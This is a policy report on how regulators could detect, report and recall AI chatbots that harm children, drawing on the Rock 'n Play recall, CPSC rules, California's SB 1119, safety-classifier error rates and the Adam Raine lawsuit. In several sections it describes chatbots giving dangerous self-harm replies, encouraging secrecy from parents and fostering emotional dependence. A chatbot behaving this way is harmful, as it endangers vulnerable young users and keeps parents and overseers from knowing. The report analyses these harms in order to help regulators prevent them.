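Hazard reports from companies don't appear in the public database of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the agency may say about a named product. Before releasing information that identifies a maker, the CPSC must send the maker a summary, normally allow 15 days for comment, and make sure that the information is accurate and fair. The maker can sue to stop the release. A company's own hazard report has stronger protection, and the agency may disclose it only if it has sued the company, accepted a corrective plan, obtained permission, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure.

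The best argument for this secrecy is that companies report earlier and more frankly if their reports won't soon be in the news. Secrecy can also keep a safe product from losing its market over a few coincidental deaths. But other safety agencies manage without such a rule. David Friedman, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, said his agency could press for the recall of deadly Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. If legislators brought chatbots under the act, section 6(b) would apply to them too, unless the legislators wrote an exception.

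### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play in October 2009 as a bed in which babies could sleep all night. It held them at an angle of 30 degrees, although medical advice was to lay babies flat on a firm surface. The fullest account is *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report from the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform that draws on company documents and interviews. Before the launch, the company's safety committee had said three times that the design was unacceptable without research into how babies would lie in it. Fisher-Price tried the product on 62 babies and consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician.

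An early warning came in June 2010, when the Australian regulator told Fisher-Price that its marketing of the product conflicted with accepted advice on safe sleep. Canadian officials would not let the company sell the product as a sleeper. The company's market research found that expectant mothers were more interested in buying a "Sleeper" than a "Soother", and in 2011 Fisher-Price stopped selling the product in Canada. In Britain, the midwives' professional body advised using it for no more than two hours a day.

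In October 2012 a mother told Fisher-Price that her two-month-old son had stopped breathing in the sleeper a year earlier. He recovered when she picked him up. That December the company learned that a 15-week-old had died in one of the sleepers. The autopsy found no specific cause. Fisher-Price emailed and phoned the person who had reported the death, heard nothing further, and closed the case. In 2013 the paediatrician Roy Benaroch wrote that routine sleep in the product was unsafe. The company replied that it met all applicable standards and that worried parents should ask their paediatricians.

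Complaints about mould, which parents could see, had more effect. In January 2013 Fisher-Price recalled about 800,000 of the sleepers for inspection after some 600 reports of mould. A death in the sleeper was harder to link to the product because it looked like any other sudden infant death.

In February 2018 the CPSC asked Fisher-Price for a full report. The company listed 14 deaths and denied that the product was defective, pointing to extra bedding and to babies who had rolled over. The agency had counted 17 deaths. That May it warned parents about inclined sleepers in general, but because of section 6(b) it didn't name the Rock 'n Play, and sales continued.

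Early in 2019, CPSC staff accidentally sent Consumer Reports data that still included product names. The magazine refused to destroy the data. On April 1 it asked the agency for comment, and the same day the CPSC gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to respond to a planned public warning. Fisher-Price offered to stop sales and send owners a new warning label. The CPSC insisted on refunds, and Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers on April 12.

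| Date | Deaths linked to the sleeper | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 1 | Fisher-Price |
| February 2018 | 14 | Fisher-Price |
| February 2018 | 17 | CPSC staff |
| April 2019, before the recall | At least 29 | Consumer Reports |
| April 12, 2019, the recall | Over 30 | CPSC |
| June 2021 | More than 50 | House committee staff |
| January 2023 | About 100, at least 8 of them after the recall | CPSC |

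The 2023 figures come from CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023). CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), a commissioner's statement from the same day, put the total at over 90 deaths. Since the recall, the agency had received about 70 more reports of deaths, so perhaps 60 of those babies had died before it. When the CPSC announced the recall, it knew of only about a third of the deaths that people later connected with the product. Publicity makes families, doctors and lawyers look again at old cases. It also leads to mistakes, and Fisher-Price says it could not confirm that the product in some reports was a Rock ‘n Play.

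The committee's staff argue that without the accidental disclosure, the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021. That is plausible but not certain, because Robert Kaye, the CPSC's head of compliance, told them that new deaths and early results from a commissioned study had also pushed the agency to act. Section 6(b) doesn't fully explain the delay, because the exception for urgent dangers that the CPSC used to give 24 hours' notice in April 2019 already existed in 2018, though the agency may have doubted that its evidence would stand up in court. The staff recommended repealing section 6(b) and creating a public database of all known deaths and serious injuries, by product name. A more modest reform would let the CPSC publish the number of deaths reported for a named product after 30 days, with a statement that nobody has yet established the cause.

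### Europe's Safety Gate

The European Union names products more readily, but only after an authority has acted. A national regulator that takes measures against a dangerous product enters the case in Safety Gate, a shared alert system. The European Commission then posts the brand, a photograph, the hazard and the measure online. The system carried 4,137 alerts in 2024, about 15% of them for toys. Consumers can report a product through the same portal, but the Commission passes their complaints to national authorities without publishing them.

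This protects companies from unproven allegations while still giving parents the product's name and picture. It would have done little about the Rock 'n Play in 2018, because the regulator hesitated, so there would have been no measure to post. SaferProducts.gov reports are less reliable, but parents can use the site before officials decide whether to act.

### What has happened to the hospital data since 2025

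From 2000, some NEISS hospitals recorded all injuries, including those that involved no product, under an arrangement with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Researchers used these data to estimate how many people needed emergency treatment for self-harm. The programme ended in April 2025 after cuts at the CDC, and a source told Carrier Management (2025) that data collection would fall by 20% to 65%.

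The CPSC is now replacing the rest of NEISS. In July 2026, it announced NEISS-R, which would take electronic records from hospitals in all 50 states, including the 14 that had no hospitals in the old sample (CPSC, 2026). The agency wants about 100 hospitals to send records to a contractor, Konza Health, which would filter them and pass the relevant parts to the agency. NEISS-R should be fully running by early 2027.

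KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission wanted Konza to receive names, addresses and diagnoses for all emergency patients, and that Konza had told hospitals they were required to take part. Mass General Brigham in Boston declined. The American Hospital Association's *AHA comment letter on Consumer Product Safety Commission agenda and priorities* (2026) supported the modernisation but reported that members were confused about how much patient information they would have to provide. Acting Chairman Feldman then told Nextgov/FCW, for *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026), that participation was voluntary and that Konza would keep contact details separately for up to six months, for the rare cases that need a follow-up.

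The manual system produces tens of thousands of errors a year, according to Nextgov/FCW, which is a good reason to replace it. But a trained coordinator can spot a product that a doctor mentioned only in passing, while software that starts from diagnosis codes may miss it. Estimates from 100 hospitals could also be less accurate than those from the old sample of 70 if many large city hospitals refuse to join.

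### Why a hospital record would rarely name a chatbot

Suppose a fifteen-year-old arrives in an emergency room after a painkiller overdose that she had discussed with a companion app for weeks. The staff need to know what she took, how much and when, but they have no medical reason to ask which apps she uses, and her parents may not know. A coordinator who reads the record would code the medicine. The NEISS manual excludes suicide attempts by adults, so an eighteen-year-old in the same position might not be in the data.

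A child who becomes withdrawn or stops sleeping is even less likely to appear in NEISS, because it counts injuries and many such children never go to an emergency room. The sample is also small. If chatbots contributed to 500 children's emergency visits a year, a sample of 70 hospitals would include about seven of those visits and a sample of 100 about ten. That is too few for a reliable national estimate, even if every record named the product.

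Hospitals could add one field for patients under 18 who have harmed themselves or are in a psychiatric crisis. Once the patient was stable, a clinician would ask whether they had talked about the self-harm or crisis with an AI chatbot or character in the past 30 days. The answers would be yes, no, unknown or declined, with a space for the product's name. The question should cover only those conversations, not chatbot use in general. The clinician should ask in private, because some teenagers would not answer truthfully in front of their parents.

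The field would be most useful for finding cases to investigate, since a "yes" would not show that the chatbot caused any harm. It would also add to the privacy problem, and hospitals already object to sharing so much information. A pilot in a few children's hospitals, with the patients' consent, would be a better start than a national requirement. The change is simpler for talking toys, since NEISS could give them their own product code.

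### What 1,331 press reports contain

Without hospital data, researchers have turned to public collections of AI failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 141 came from the AIAAIC repository, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 1,143 from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The incidents cover much more than chatbots. In one, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student.

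Each incident received one code for the harm to the child, one for any wider harm to society, and one for the failure most directly involved. After a pilot, two researchers coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. To check reliability, the team compared the two researchers' original codes for 150 randomly chosen incidents, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement on flags marking a plausible worst case was 0.58 on a similar scale.

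| Harm to the child | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualised images (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), worsening health (66) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical and health | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy and security | 75 | Loss of privacy |
| Other categories | 40 | |
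| Too little information to code | 112 | |

The coders classified the death of Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager in the *Garcia* case, as a loss of life under physical harm rather than as self-harm. The 69 self-harm cases therefore omit the best-known suicide linked to AI and are not a complete count of such suicides.

The researchers conclude that failures in how companies and institutions deploy AI are much more common than faults in the models. They coded 779 incidents as deployment failures, 297 as misuse, 196 as model or technical failures and 59 as privacy failures. Their coders disagreed most over whether a company had broken a regulation or only a social norm, and whether misuse was malicious or only improper. Each disagreement was between categories in the same group, so the group totals may be more reliable than the agreement score of 0.67 suggests. However, outsiders can rarely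 see inside a model, so reporters may describe a training fault as a bad deployment decision.

Jiao and colleagues warn that their counts measure how often each harm is reported, not how often it happens. A thirteen-year-old who gradually stops seeing her friends doesn't prompt the police inquiry and news story that a deepfake scandal at a school does. The collection includes no children's own accounts, and most of its sources are in English. The researchers also did not code which company or product was involved, so a regulator couldn't use the coded data to identify a dangerous app. They recommend mandatory reports with fields for the child's age band, the setting, the type of company, whether the AI depicted the child, and whether the child had used the product. The last field matters because girls shown in deepfake images have usually never opened the app that made the images.

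### California's two reporting channels

California has created a more direct route for families with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The bill grew partly out of a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed and then dropped after critics argued that the legislature should handle the matter. The state Senate passed an early version 39–0, and the two houses agreed on the final text on August 31.

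The signed text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires operators that let children use a companion chatbot to offer a "public incident reporting mechanism" from July 1, 2027. Third parties can use it to tell the operator about an incident involving a risk to children. Parents and teachers clearly qualify as third parties, but the child may not. The law sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the operator to investigate or to send the report to the state.

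The channel is "public" only in the sense that the public can file reports through it. An earlier version, described in an Assembly committee's July analysis, would also have let people see other reports made through the channel, but the final text omits this. A mother who reports that a character discussed suicide with her son will therefore not learn whether 40 other families have reported the same character. Private parties can't sue over the duty to provide a channel, so only public prosecutors can act against an operator that ignores it. An operator that checks ages and bars children doesn't need a channel, even if some children get past the check.

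The Attorney General must open a separate channel by January 1, 2028, for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. This channel will probably be more valuable, because a single office will receive complaints about every operator and can notice when several apps fail in the same week. But the law describes it in only one sentence, which doesn't specify what a complaint must contain, whether the office must tell the operator about it, or whether the office must publish anything. The July version would have required a yearly public report and given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final text includes neither. The Attorney General could still publish totals voluntarily, and has a year to design a complaint form that makes them useful.

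### False, malicious and duplicate reports

An open channel will attract bad reports. A father may blame the wrong app, a teenager may invent a conversation as a joke, and a rival company or a campaigner could use a chatbot to write hundreds of convincing complaints. Screenshots are easy to fake. Bad reports can also lead to lawsuits. In 2012 a maker of baby carriers, suing under a pseudonym, persuaded a federal judge to block a SaferProducts.gov report that linked its product to an infant's death, because the report was misleading.

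The harm from a false report depends mainly on what the regulator does with it. If an office receives 1,000 reports a month and spends 15 minutes sorting each one, sorting takes 250 hours, the work of fewer than two full-time staff, even if half of the reports are useless. But if the office publishes a false report that names a company, the company could lose many customers. A regulator should therefore accept reports freely but be more careful about which ones it publishes.

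Reports about chatbots are in one respect easier to check than reports about cribs, because the operator can look for the conversation in its records if the family gives the account name and the time. Comparing screenshots with those records would expose most fakes. Failure to find a conversation is weaker evidence against a report, because the operator may have deleted it or may have a reason not to find it. The regulator therefore needs the power to inspect the records itself.

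The office should treat duplicate reports differently from fake ones. If a parent, a school and a lawyer all report the same death, the office should count it once but keep all three accounts. If thirty families report the same behaviour on the same weekend, their reports are not duplicates, even if the wording is similar, and may be the first sign of a faulty update. Staff can usually tell these cases apart by comparing dates, ages and products. A regulator can ask an operator about a cluster of reports before deciding how many amount to evidence of a defect.

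Publishing a conversation about self-harm may also identify a child and describe a method that others could copy, a risk that crib reports mostly don't carry. The public version should give the product, month, age band and type of harm, and leave out the conversation. The regulator could name a product once staff had checked, say, five reports from separate families. It should allow the operator to comment but not to delay publication by more than a few days. For a death or a clear danger, it should be able to name the product after one report.

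### A usable report form

A parent may be in great distress when she fills in the form, so it has to be short. The top of the page should include emergency and crisis numbers and a request not to delete the app or the account. Most of the fields could be tick boxes, and only the product, the date and a description should be compulsory.

| Field | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| Who is reporting, and contact details | Lets staff ask questions and discourages invented reports; never published |
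| Product, and character if there is one | Separates a faulty character from a faulty app |
| How the child reached it: app, website, toy, or inside another service | Helps to identify the operator |
| Date and approximate time | Shows which version was running |
| Child's age band | Shows whether age settings should have applied |
| Whether the child used the product or someone used it to depict the child | Captures victims of deepfakes |
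| What happened, in the reporter's own words | Preserves details that no tick box anticipates |
| Result: no harm yet, distress, missed school, medical care, death | Sets the order in which staff read reports |
| Screenshots or a link to the conversation, if available | Allows a check against the operator's records |
| Whether the reporter has told the company, a hospital, the police or another agency | Helps staff to find duplicates |
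| Permission to share the report with the operator | Protects families who fear a dispute with the company |

The form should not ask parents to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, or to name the underlying model, which they can't know. Teenagers should be able to submit it themselves, because most young users who see something wrong don't tell a trusted adult.

Operators could make their own reporting channel better than any government website by putting a report button inside the chat. The button would automatically attach the conversation and the product version, and give the child or parent a receipt number. If the family later complained to the Attorney General, they could enter that number to show when the operator first heard about the problem.

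## Finding harm in the company's own conversation records

A crib maker usually learns of an injury from a complaint. A chatbot's operator often has the whole conversation on its servers and can search it with software for signs of danger. That should make harm easier to find, but the software raises many false alarms, and the records contain some of the most private things children write.

### How automated detection works

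The usual tool is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. It gives each message a score, say 0.82. A score above a threshold set by the operator triggers a response, such as showing a helpline number, alerting an employee or notifying a parent. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applies its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

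It makes sense to set a different threshold for each response. An unnecessary helpline notice takes a child a few seconds to read, so a low score can trigger the notice. A call to the police needs much stronger evidence, and a person should read the conversation first.

A single message is often ambiguous. A girl who writes "I can't do this any more" may mean her algebra homework. Scoring messages one at a time also lets mistakes accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a child who sends 200 messages a week has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each week, assuming the mistakes are independent. Software that scores whole conversations can use the context and detect when warning signs become more frequent.

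Operators can score the chatbot's replies as well as the child's messages. The replies matter more for a recall system, because a child may be distressed for reasons unrelated to the product. A reply that urges her to hide her distress from her parents points to a fault in the chatbot.

Detecting harm does little good if the company responds weakly. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis of California's SB 1119, OpenAI had banned her account eight months before the attack, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not alert the Canadian police. After the attack, the company discovered that she had opened another account.

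### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages. If the same rate held for one million children using a chatbot in one week, 1,500 of them would have such conversations.

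Suppose 1,500 of a million children are at risk, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 1,350 of the children at risk and flags 9,985 who are not. Although it judges about 99% of the million correctly, roughly seven out of eight flags are false. The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more children at risk. In this invented example, the higher threshold catches 60% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

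| Result for one million children in a week | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 900 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 600 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 47% |
| Full-time reviewers needed, at ten minutes per alarm | 54 | 9 |

When a harm is rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only one child in 10,000 were in immediate danger, the lower threshold would find 90 of the 100 such children in a million and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

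Staff can count false alarms by reviewing the alarms, but to estimate how many children the classifier missed, they have to read conversations it did not flag. At the lower threshold, the 150 missed children are among almost 989,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would need to check about 6,600 children at random to expect to find one. Concentrating on scores just below the threshold would be more efficient. Complaints from families also help, because an operator can look up each case and see whether its software flagged anything.

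### What OpenAI has disclosed

Along with its suicide figures, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. The Assembly committee's analysis converts the psychosis figure into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. With that many users, OpenAI's suicide figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

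These numbers are more than a year old and less reliable than they look. In the example above, an operator that simply counted its alarms at the lower threshold would report that 1.1% of children were at risk, over seven times the true rate. OpenAI did not explain how it corrected for false alarms, but it warned that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly and that later figures may not be comparable.

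Like the crisis notices that SB 243 counts, these estimates describe the users more than the product. A regulator would learn more from the rate of bad replies. OpenAI reported that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update had cut replies that fell short of its own standards by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one crucial reply, 42,000 people a week would still get a bad one in the first case, and 4,200 in the second.

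OpenAI published results from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. When clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any automated count can be.

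The most useful addition would be separate figures for children. According to ITIF, OpenAI now estimates users' ages from signals such as the age of the account and when the user is active. A company that can adjust its chatbot for a user it believes is fifteen can also publish how often its replies to such users go wrong. Some ages would be misjudged, but the figures would still be far more informative than an average across users of all ages.

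### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found his conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August, and their lawyers, Edelson PC, later set out the allegations in more detail in the *First Amended Complaint*.

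The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was sixteen. The lawyers say that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it could have done so or sent the messages to a human reviewer.

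If these numbers are right, false alarms do not explain what happened. Even a strict threshold of 90% would have produced 23 alerts about one boy, and the weekly trend was clearer evidence than any single score. But the classifier was also unreliable, because by the family's account it gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for his death.

The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that gives an accuracy of up to 99.8% for detecting self-harm content. That figure is almost meaningless for a rare harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99.95% of them. Regulators should ask what share of real cases the software finds and what share of its alarms are correct.

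OpenAI denies responsibility. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in a November 2025 court filing, the company called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The chat history can help determine whether the replies contributed to his death, but it probably can't settle that question alone.

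The case is now part of a coordinated group of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, listed in the court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Character Technologies made the same argument about its app in *Garcia*.

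OpenAI also faces legal pressure from the opposite direction. On October 13, 2026, private plaintiffs filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. The next day, eight state attorneys general sued the company, with many claims that resembled earlier ones against Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes both suits. A company in this position has reason to worry about both keeping and deleting children's conversations.

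### Deletion and parent notice under SB 1119

California's legislature had to choose between these risks when it wrote SB 1119, which it named after Adam Raine. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 put children's accounts in "ephemeral mode" by default. It would have required operators to permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them, and to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm.

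The privacy case for deletion is strong. Once a conversation is deleted, hackers can't steal it, the company can't use it for advertising, and curious employees can't read it. But if ephemeral mode had been on, OpenAI's servers would have held only two days' worth of Adam Raine's nearly seven months of conversations when he died. The early flagged messages would have been gone, and his parents might have found nothing on his devices. They filed their lawsuit 137 days after his death. Charbel Habib, the father in the newest of the San Francisco cases, waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his son's devices.

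Deletion would also hide faults that affect many children at once. In the earlier example of filters that fail over a weekend, the first conversations would start disappearing on Sunday evening, before anyone had counted the children affected.

The final law contains neither the 48-hour deletion nor the 12-hour notice. According to the text on GovBuddy, its main duties from July 2027 are these:

- **Memory:** operators must by default stop a chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change this. The operator may still store the conversations. There are special rules for users aged 16 and over.
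- **Imminent danger:** if the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent as soon as practicable or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may do both.
- **Preservation:** an operator that has given such a notice, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, must keep those that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. It may not delete the account during that time.

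When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, California's statute lets the operator choose the crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator then has to tell a parent only if it later learns of a death or serious self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat.

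That choice may also affect whether the operator must keep the conversation. Giving "notice" triggers the duty to preserve it, but the law uses that word for telling a parent, and connecting a child to a crisis line probably does not count. An operator that chooses the crisis line might therefore be free to delete the conversation until it learns that the child was seriously hurt. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the operator to preserve the conversation whenever it determines that a threat is credible and imminent, whichever response it chooses.

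The preservation duty also leaves out important records. It covers conversations about self-harm, but not sexual conversations or the months in which a child came to depend on a character. It doesn't mention the model version or the hidden instructions, though separate audit rules require large operators to keep some documentation. An investigator could therefore have the full text of a dangerous conversation and still not know which version of the chatbot the child was using.

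### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A **legal hold** is an order or duty to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. A specific hold affects few people, and courts already know how to use one. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI only days to hand over an alleged stalker's chat logs, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported. But a hold can't recover conversations the operator has already deleted, and it can be too broad. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, including those of people with no connection to the dispute.

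The operator would make a **sealed incident copy** earlier, when a reviewer confirmed a serious alert or a family pressed the report button. The copy would include the conversation, model version, hidden instructions, filter settings and memory notes. The operator would encrypt it, and a regulator or court would hold the key, so the company couldn't edit the copy or use it for training. This method would miss any danger that nobody noticed. Without human review, it would also capture thousands of false alarms, so the operator should delete a copy once a reviewer finds no danger and nobody has complained.

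A **version log** records the time of each reply, the model, the instructions and filters in use, the age setting and the classifier's scores, but not the text of the conversation. Operators could keep such logs for years at little cost. If a family has screenshots, the log shows which version produced the replies in them. In a case like Adam Raine's, it would still show the rising number of flagged messages after the text was deleted. The scores are still sensitive, because a record that a particular fourteen-year-old scored 0.93 for self-harm is close to a medical record. The operator should store them under a code instead of a name.

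**Vetted researchers** could study a sample of conversations, with names removed, on a secure computer that the operator or regulator controls. They could look for harms that the operator's classifier doesn't cover and estimate how many cases it misses. A child may still be identifiable without her name if she mentions her school, her friends and her illness. SB 1119 also limits how operators may share children's information. It has an exception for protecting users' safety, but does not make clear whether independent research would qualify.

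An invented case illustrates the differences. A fifteen-year-old dies on March 1 after four months of conversations with a companion app that deletes everything after 48 hours. A reviewer had confirmed an alert about her on January 20. Her parents find some screenshots on her phone and write to the operator on April 15.

| Remedy | What an investigator could obtain, besides the screenshots |
|---|---|
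| Legal hold from April 15 | No conversations, because the last ones disappeared by March 3 |
| Sealed copy from January 20 | The conversations from January 18 to 20, and later ones if the operator keeps adding to the copy |
| Version log | Times, versions and scores for all four months, but no words |
| Researcher access | Nothing about her own case, but perhaps a pattern among other users |

Keeping all conversations for 90 days would have saved everything since mid-January, but a hacker could then steal about 45 times as much text as under the 48-hour rule. A version log for every user, with sealed copies for confirmed alerts and complaints, would preserve most of the useful evidence with much less risk to privacy. This would still do little for children whom the classifier missed, so it would be reasonable to keep ordinary conversations for a few weeks rather than two days. New conversations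 should be added to a sealed copy until the case closes, because what the chatbot said after an alert may be the most important evidence.

### When the parent is the danger

Some children are afraid of their linked parent. Under SB 1119, an operator doesn't have to notify a parent of an imminent threat if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and when it does notify a parent, it must tell the child.

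The operator can use this exception only if it knows about the danger. Suppose a thirteen-year-old writes on Monday that her stepfather hits her, and on Friday that she wants to die. If the operator deleted Monday's conversation on Wednesday, it might send Friday's alert to the stepfather. The final law's limits on memory don't apply to information needed for a child's safety, so an operator could keep a short note, "do not alert the linked parent," without the details. The note would have to be invisible in the parent's account.

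Two other provisions protect the child less well. If the operator learns that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations before it has notified a parent, it must notify one "if practicable", with no exception for a dangerous parent. An operator that rightly stayed silent on Friday might have to contact the stepfather after she harmed herself, if he is her legal guardian. The law also leaves parents free to request a child's data under California's privacy law, and that data could include the preserved conversation in which she described the abuse. A court might read exceptions into both provisions, but it would be safer for the legislature to write them.

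Virginia's shelved SB 796 would have sent warnings of imminent danger to emergency services or the police instead of a parent, though officers who arrive at the house may well then speak to the parent. A teenager could also choose another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working to let people add trusted contacts.

ITIF would go further for AI companions that act like teachers, therapists or nurses, who must report suspected child abuse. It wants Congress to give these products similar obligations, but warns that a loose definition could cover far more technology than intended. Alerts can also be false, because children write stories about cruel parents and complain about strict ones. Reporting every alert automatically would overwhelm child protection offices and frighten innocent families, so a trained person should read the conversation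 first. Meanwhile, the chatbot can give the child a helpline number and ask whether she is safe at home that night.

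## Judging whether a set of incidents shows a defect

Thirty reports about a product may mean that it is faulty, or only that many people use it. CPSC staff first decide whether the product has a defect, and then whether the defect creates a "substantial product hazard", the usual legal ground for ordering a recall.

### How the CPSC judges a hazard

Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations, a defect is a fault, flaw or irregularity that makes a product weak or inadequate. It can lie in the design, warnings or instructions, so a product made exactly as designed can still be defective. One example in the regulations is a kite made of material that conducts electricity, which makes the kite prettier but also defective, because it can touch a power line. A knife isn't defective for being sharp, because it has to be sharp to be useful. Staff weigh a product's usefulness against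 the kind of injury it can cause, who is exposed, how obvious the danger is, whether the warnings are adequate, and whether the company could have foreseen any misuse.

If there is a defect, staff consider its pattern, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. Any one of these can be enough. Severity covers how bad an injury could be, how likely it is and who uses the product. The regulations specifically mention children. The table applies these criteria to the recalled Boo Bunnie toy and to a chatbot.

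| Criterion | Boo Bunnie's plastic cube | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of defect | The same part cracks in the same way | Bad replies appear partly at random |
| Number of units | About 227,500 sold in the United States | Every user of a version, each with different memories and settings |
| Severity | A child can swallow sharp pieces | Anything from brief distress to death, sometimes after months |
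| Likelihood | 20 reports, or one for every 11,400 toys | Unclear, because some users would have come to harm anyway |
| Vulnerability of users | Small children, who put things in their mouths | Often lonely or depressed children, who may use it most |

Staff make a preliminary judgement. If the company contests the case, the commissioners decide whether the hazard is substantial, and a court decides whether a danger is imminent. Meeting a voluntary standard may help the company but isn't decisive.

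The regulations' most useful example for chatbots is a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide builds up, but doesn't. Even though nobody knows why it fails, the fan is defective because people rely on it. Advertised age settings or crisis protections that don't work are much like the fan, and a regulator shouldn't have to trace the fault to one layer of software before calling it a defect.

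A chatbot's warmth is harder to judge. An operator would compare it to the sharpness of the knife, arguing that people don't want a cold companion. The regulator would have to show that the risky feature is more like the kite's material, and that the company could offer friendly conversation without, for example, having a character beg a child not to leave.

### What makes a chatbot harder to judge

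Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm. An investigator who tries 100 such conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A service with 50,000 of these conversations a month would still give about 50 dangerous answers each month.

Some harm builds up over many replies that each look harmless. A chatbot character might tell a fourteen-year-old every evening that it understands her better than her friends do, and after ten weeks she might have stopped seeing them. By then the operator may have changed the model twice. An investigator who reads only the last conversation, or tests only the latest version, would miss the cause.

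Some incidents involve users who were already at risk. OpenAI says that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, which matters in a lawsuit about why he died. A regulator, however, needs to determine whether the product makes such deaths more likely among the children who use it, and it can do that without settling any one case. The CPSC's criteria treat vulnerable users as a reason for more caution, so a child's existing depression is a poor defence for a product that depressed children foreseeably use.

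### How many suicide attempts to expect anyway

Suicide attempts happen with or without chatbots, whereas a child can't swallow pieces of a plastic cube without the cube. For suicide attempts, a regulator therefore first needs the base rate, meaning how often they would happen anyway.

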